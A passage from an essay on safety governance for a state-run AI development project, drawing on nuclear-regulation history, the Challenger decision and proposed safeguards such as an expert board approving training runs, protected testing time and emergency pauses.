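A state developer's delays would be most useful if a regulator outside its control could refuse permission. Congress split up the AEC in 1974, separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The new regulator was independent, but Rothwell notes that rapid change in the industry and a series of accidents overwhelmed its staff. An AI regulator would need enough experts to understand new models and authority over military and internal use. It would also have to give permission explicitly, so that a developer couldn't take silence for consent, as the managers at Chernobyl did.

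A state program can be safe without an independent regulator. The US naval reactor program that Rickover led still largely regulates itself, and it reports no reactor accident in more than 70 years. The Soviet navy, by contrast, rushed its first nuclear missile submarine, K-19, into service to catch up with the Americans. One of its reactors lost coolant in 1961, and eight of the crew died from radiation within weeks. Rickover had enough authority to delay a ship over a faulty pipe. A state AI developer could try to copy that arrangement, but its safety would then depend heavily on appointing the right person.

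Safety work also needs time that earlier delays can't cut into. If the law required three months of testing after a model was finished, a late delivery of chips couldn't shorten the testing. The testers would need access to the complete model and enough computing power of their own, or they would spend much of the three months waiting.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes further safeguards for a single US government project to build artificial general intelligence. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or reject new training runs. Managers would have to present evidence that each new stage was safe before starting it, which would avoid the reversed burden of proof in the *Challenger* decision. Staff who disagreed could have someone else argue their case anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the objection instead of just recording it. A separate team would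 estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage.

Some of these measures would help the project respond faster in an emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an emergency channel for warnings, similar to the one US intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Technical staff could also order an emergency pause. The proposals draw on interviews with experts, and nobody has tested them on a real project.

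They also assume that the government would accept being told to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to keep open the option of abandoning the goal if they can't build such a system safely. But a government determined to continue could change the law that restrained it. In the 1970s, the TVA lost a court case over its Tellico Dam under the Endangered Species Act, and Congress then exempted the dam from the law.
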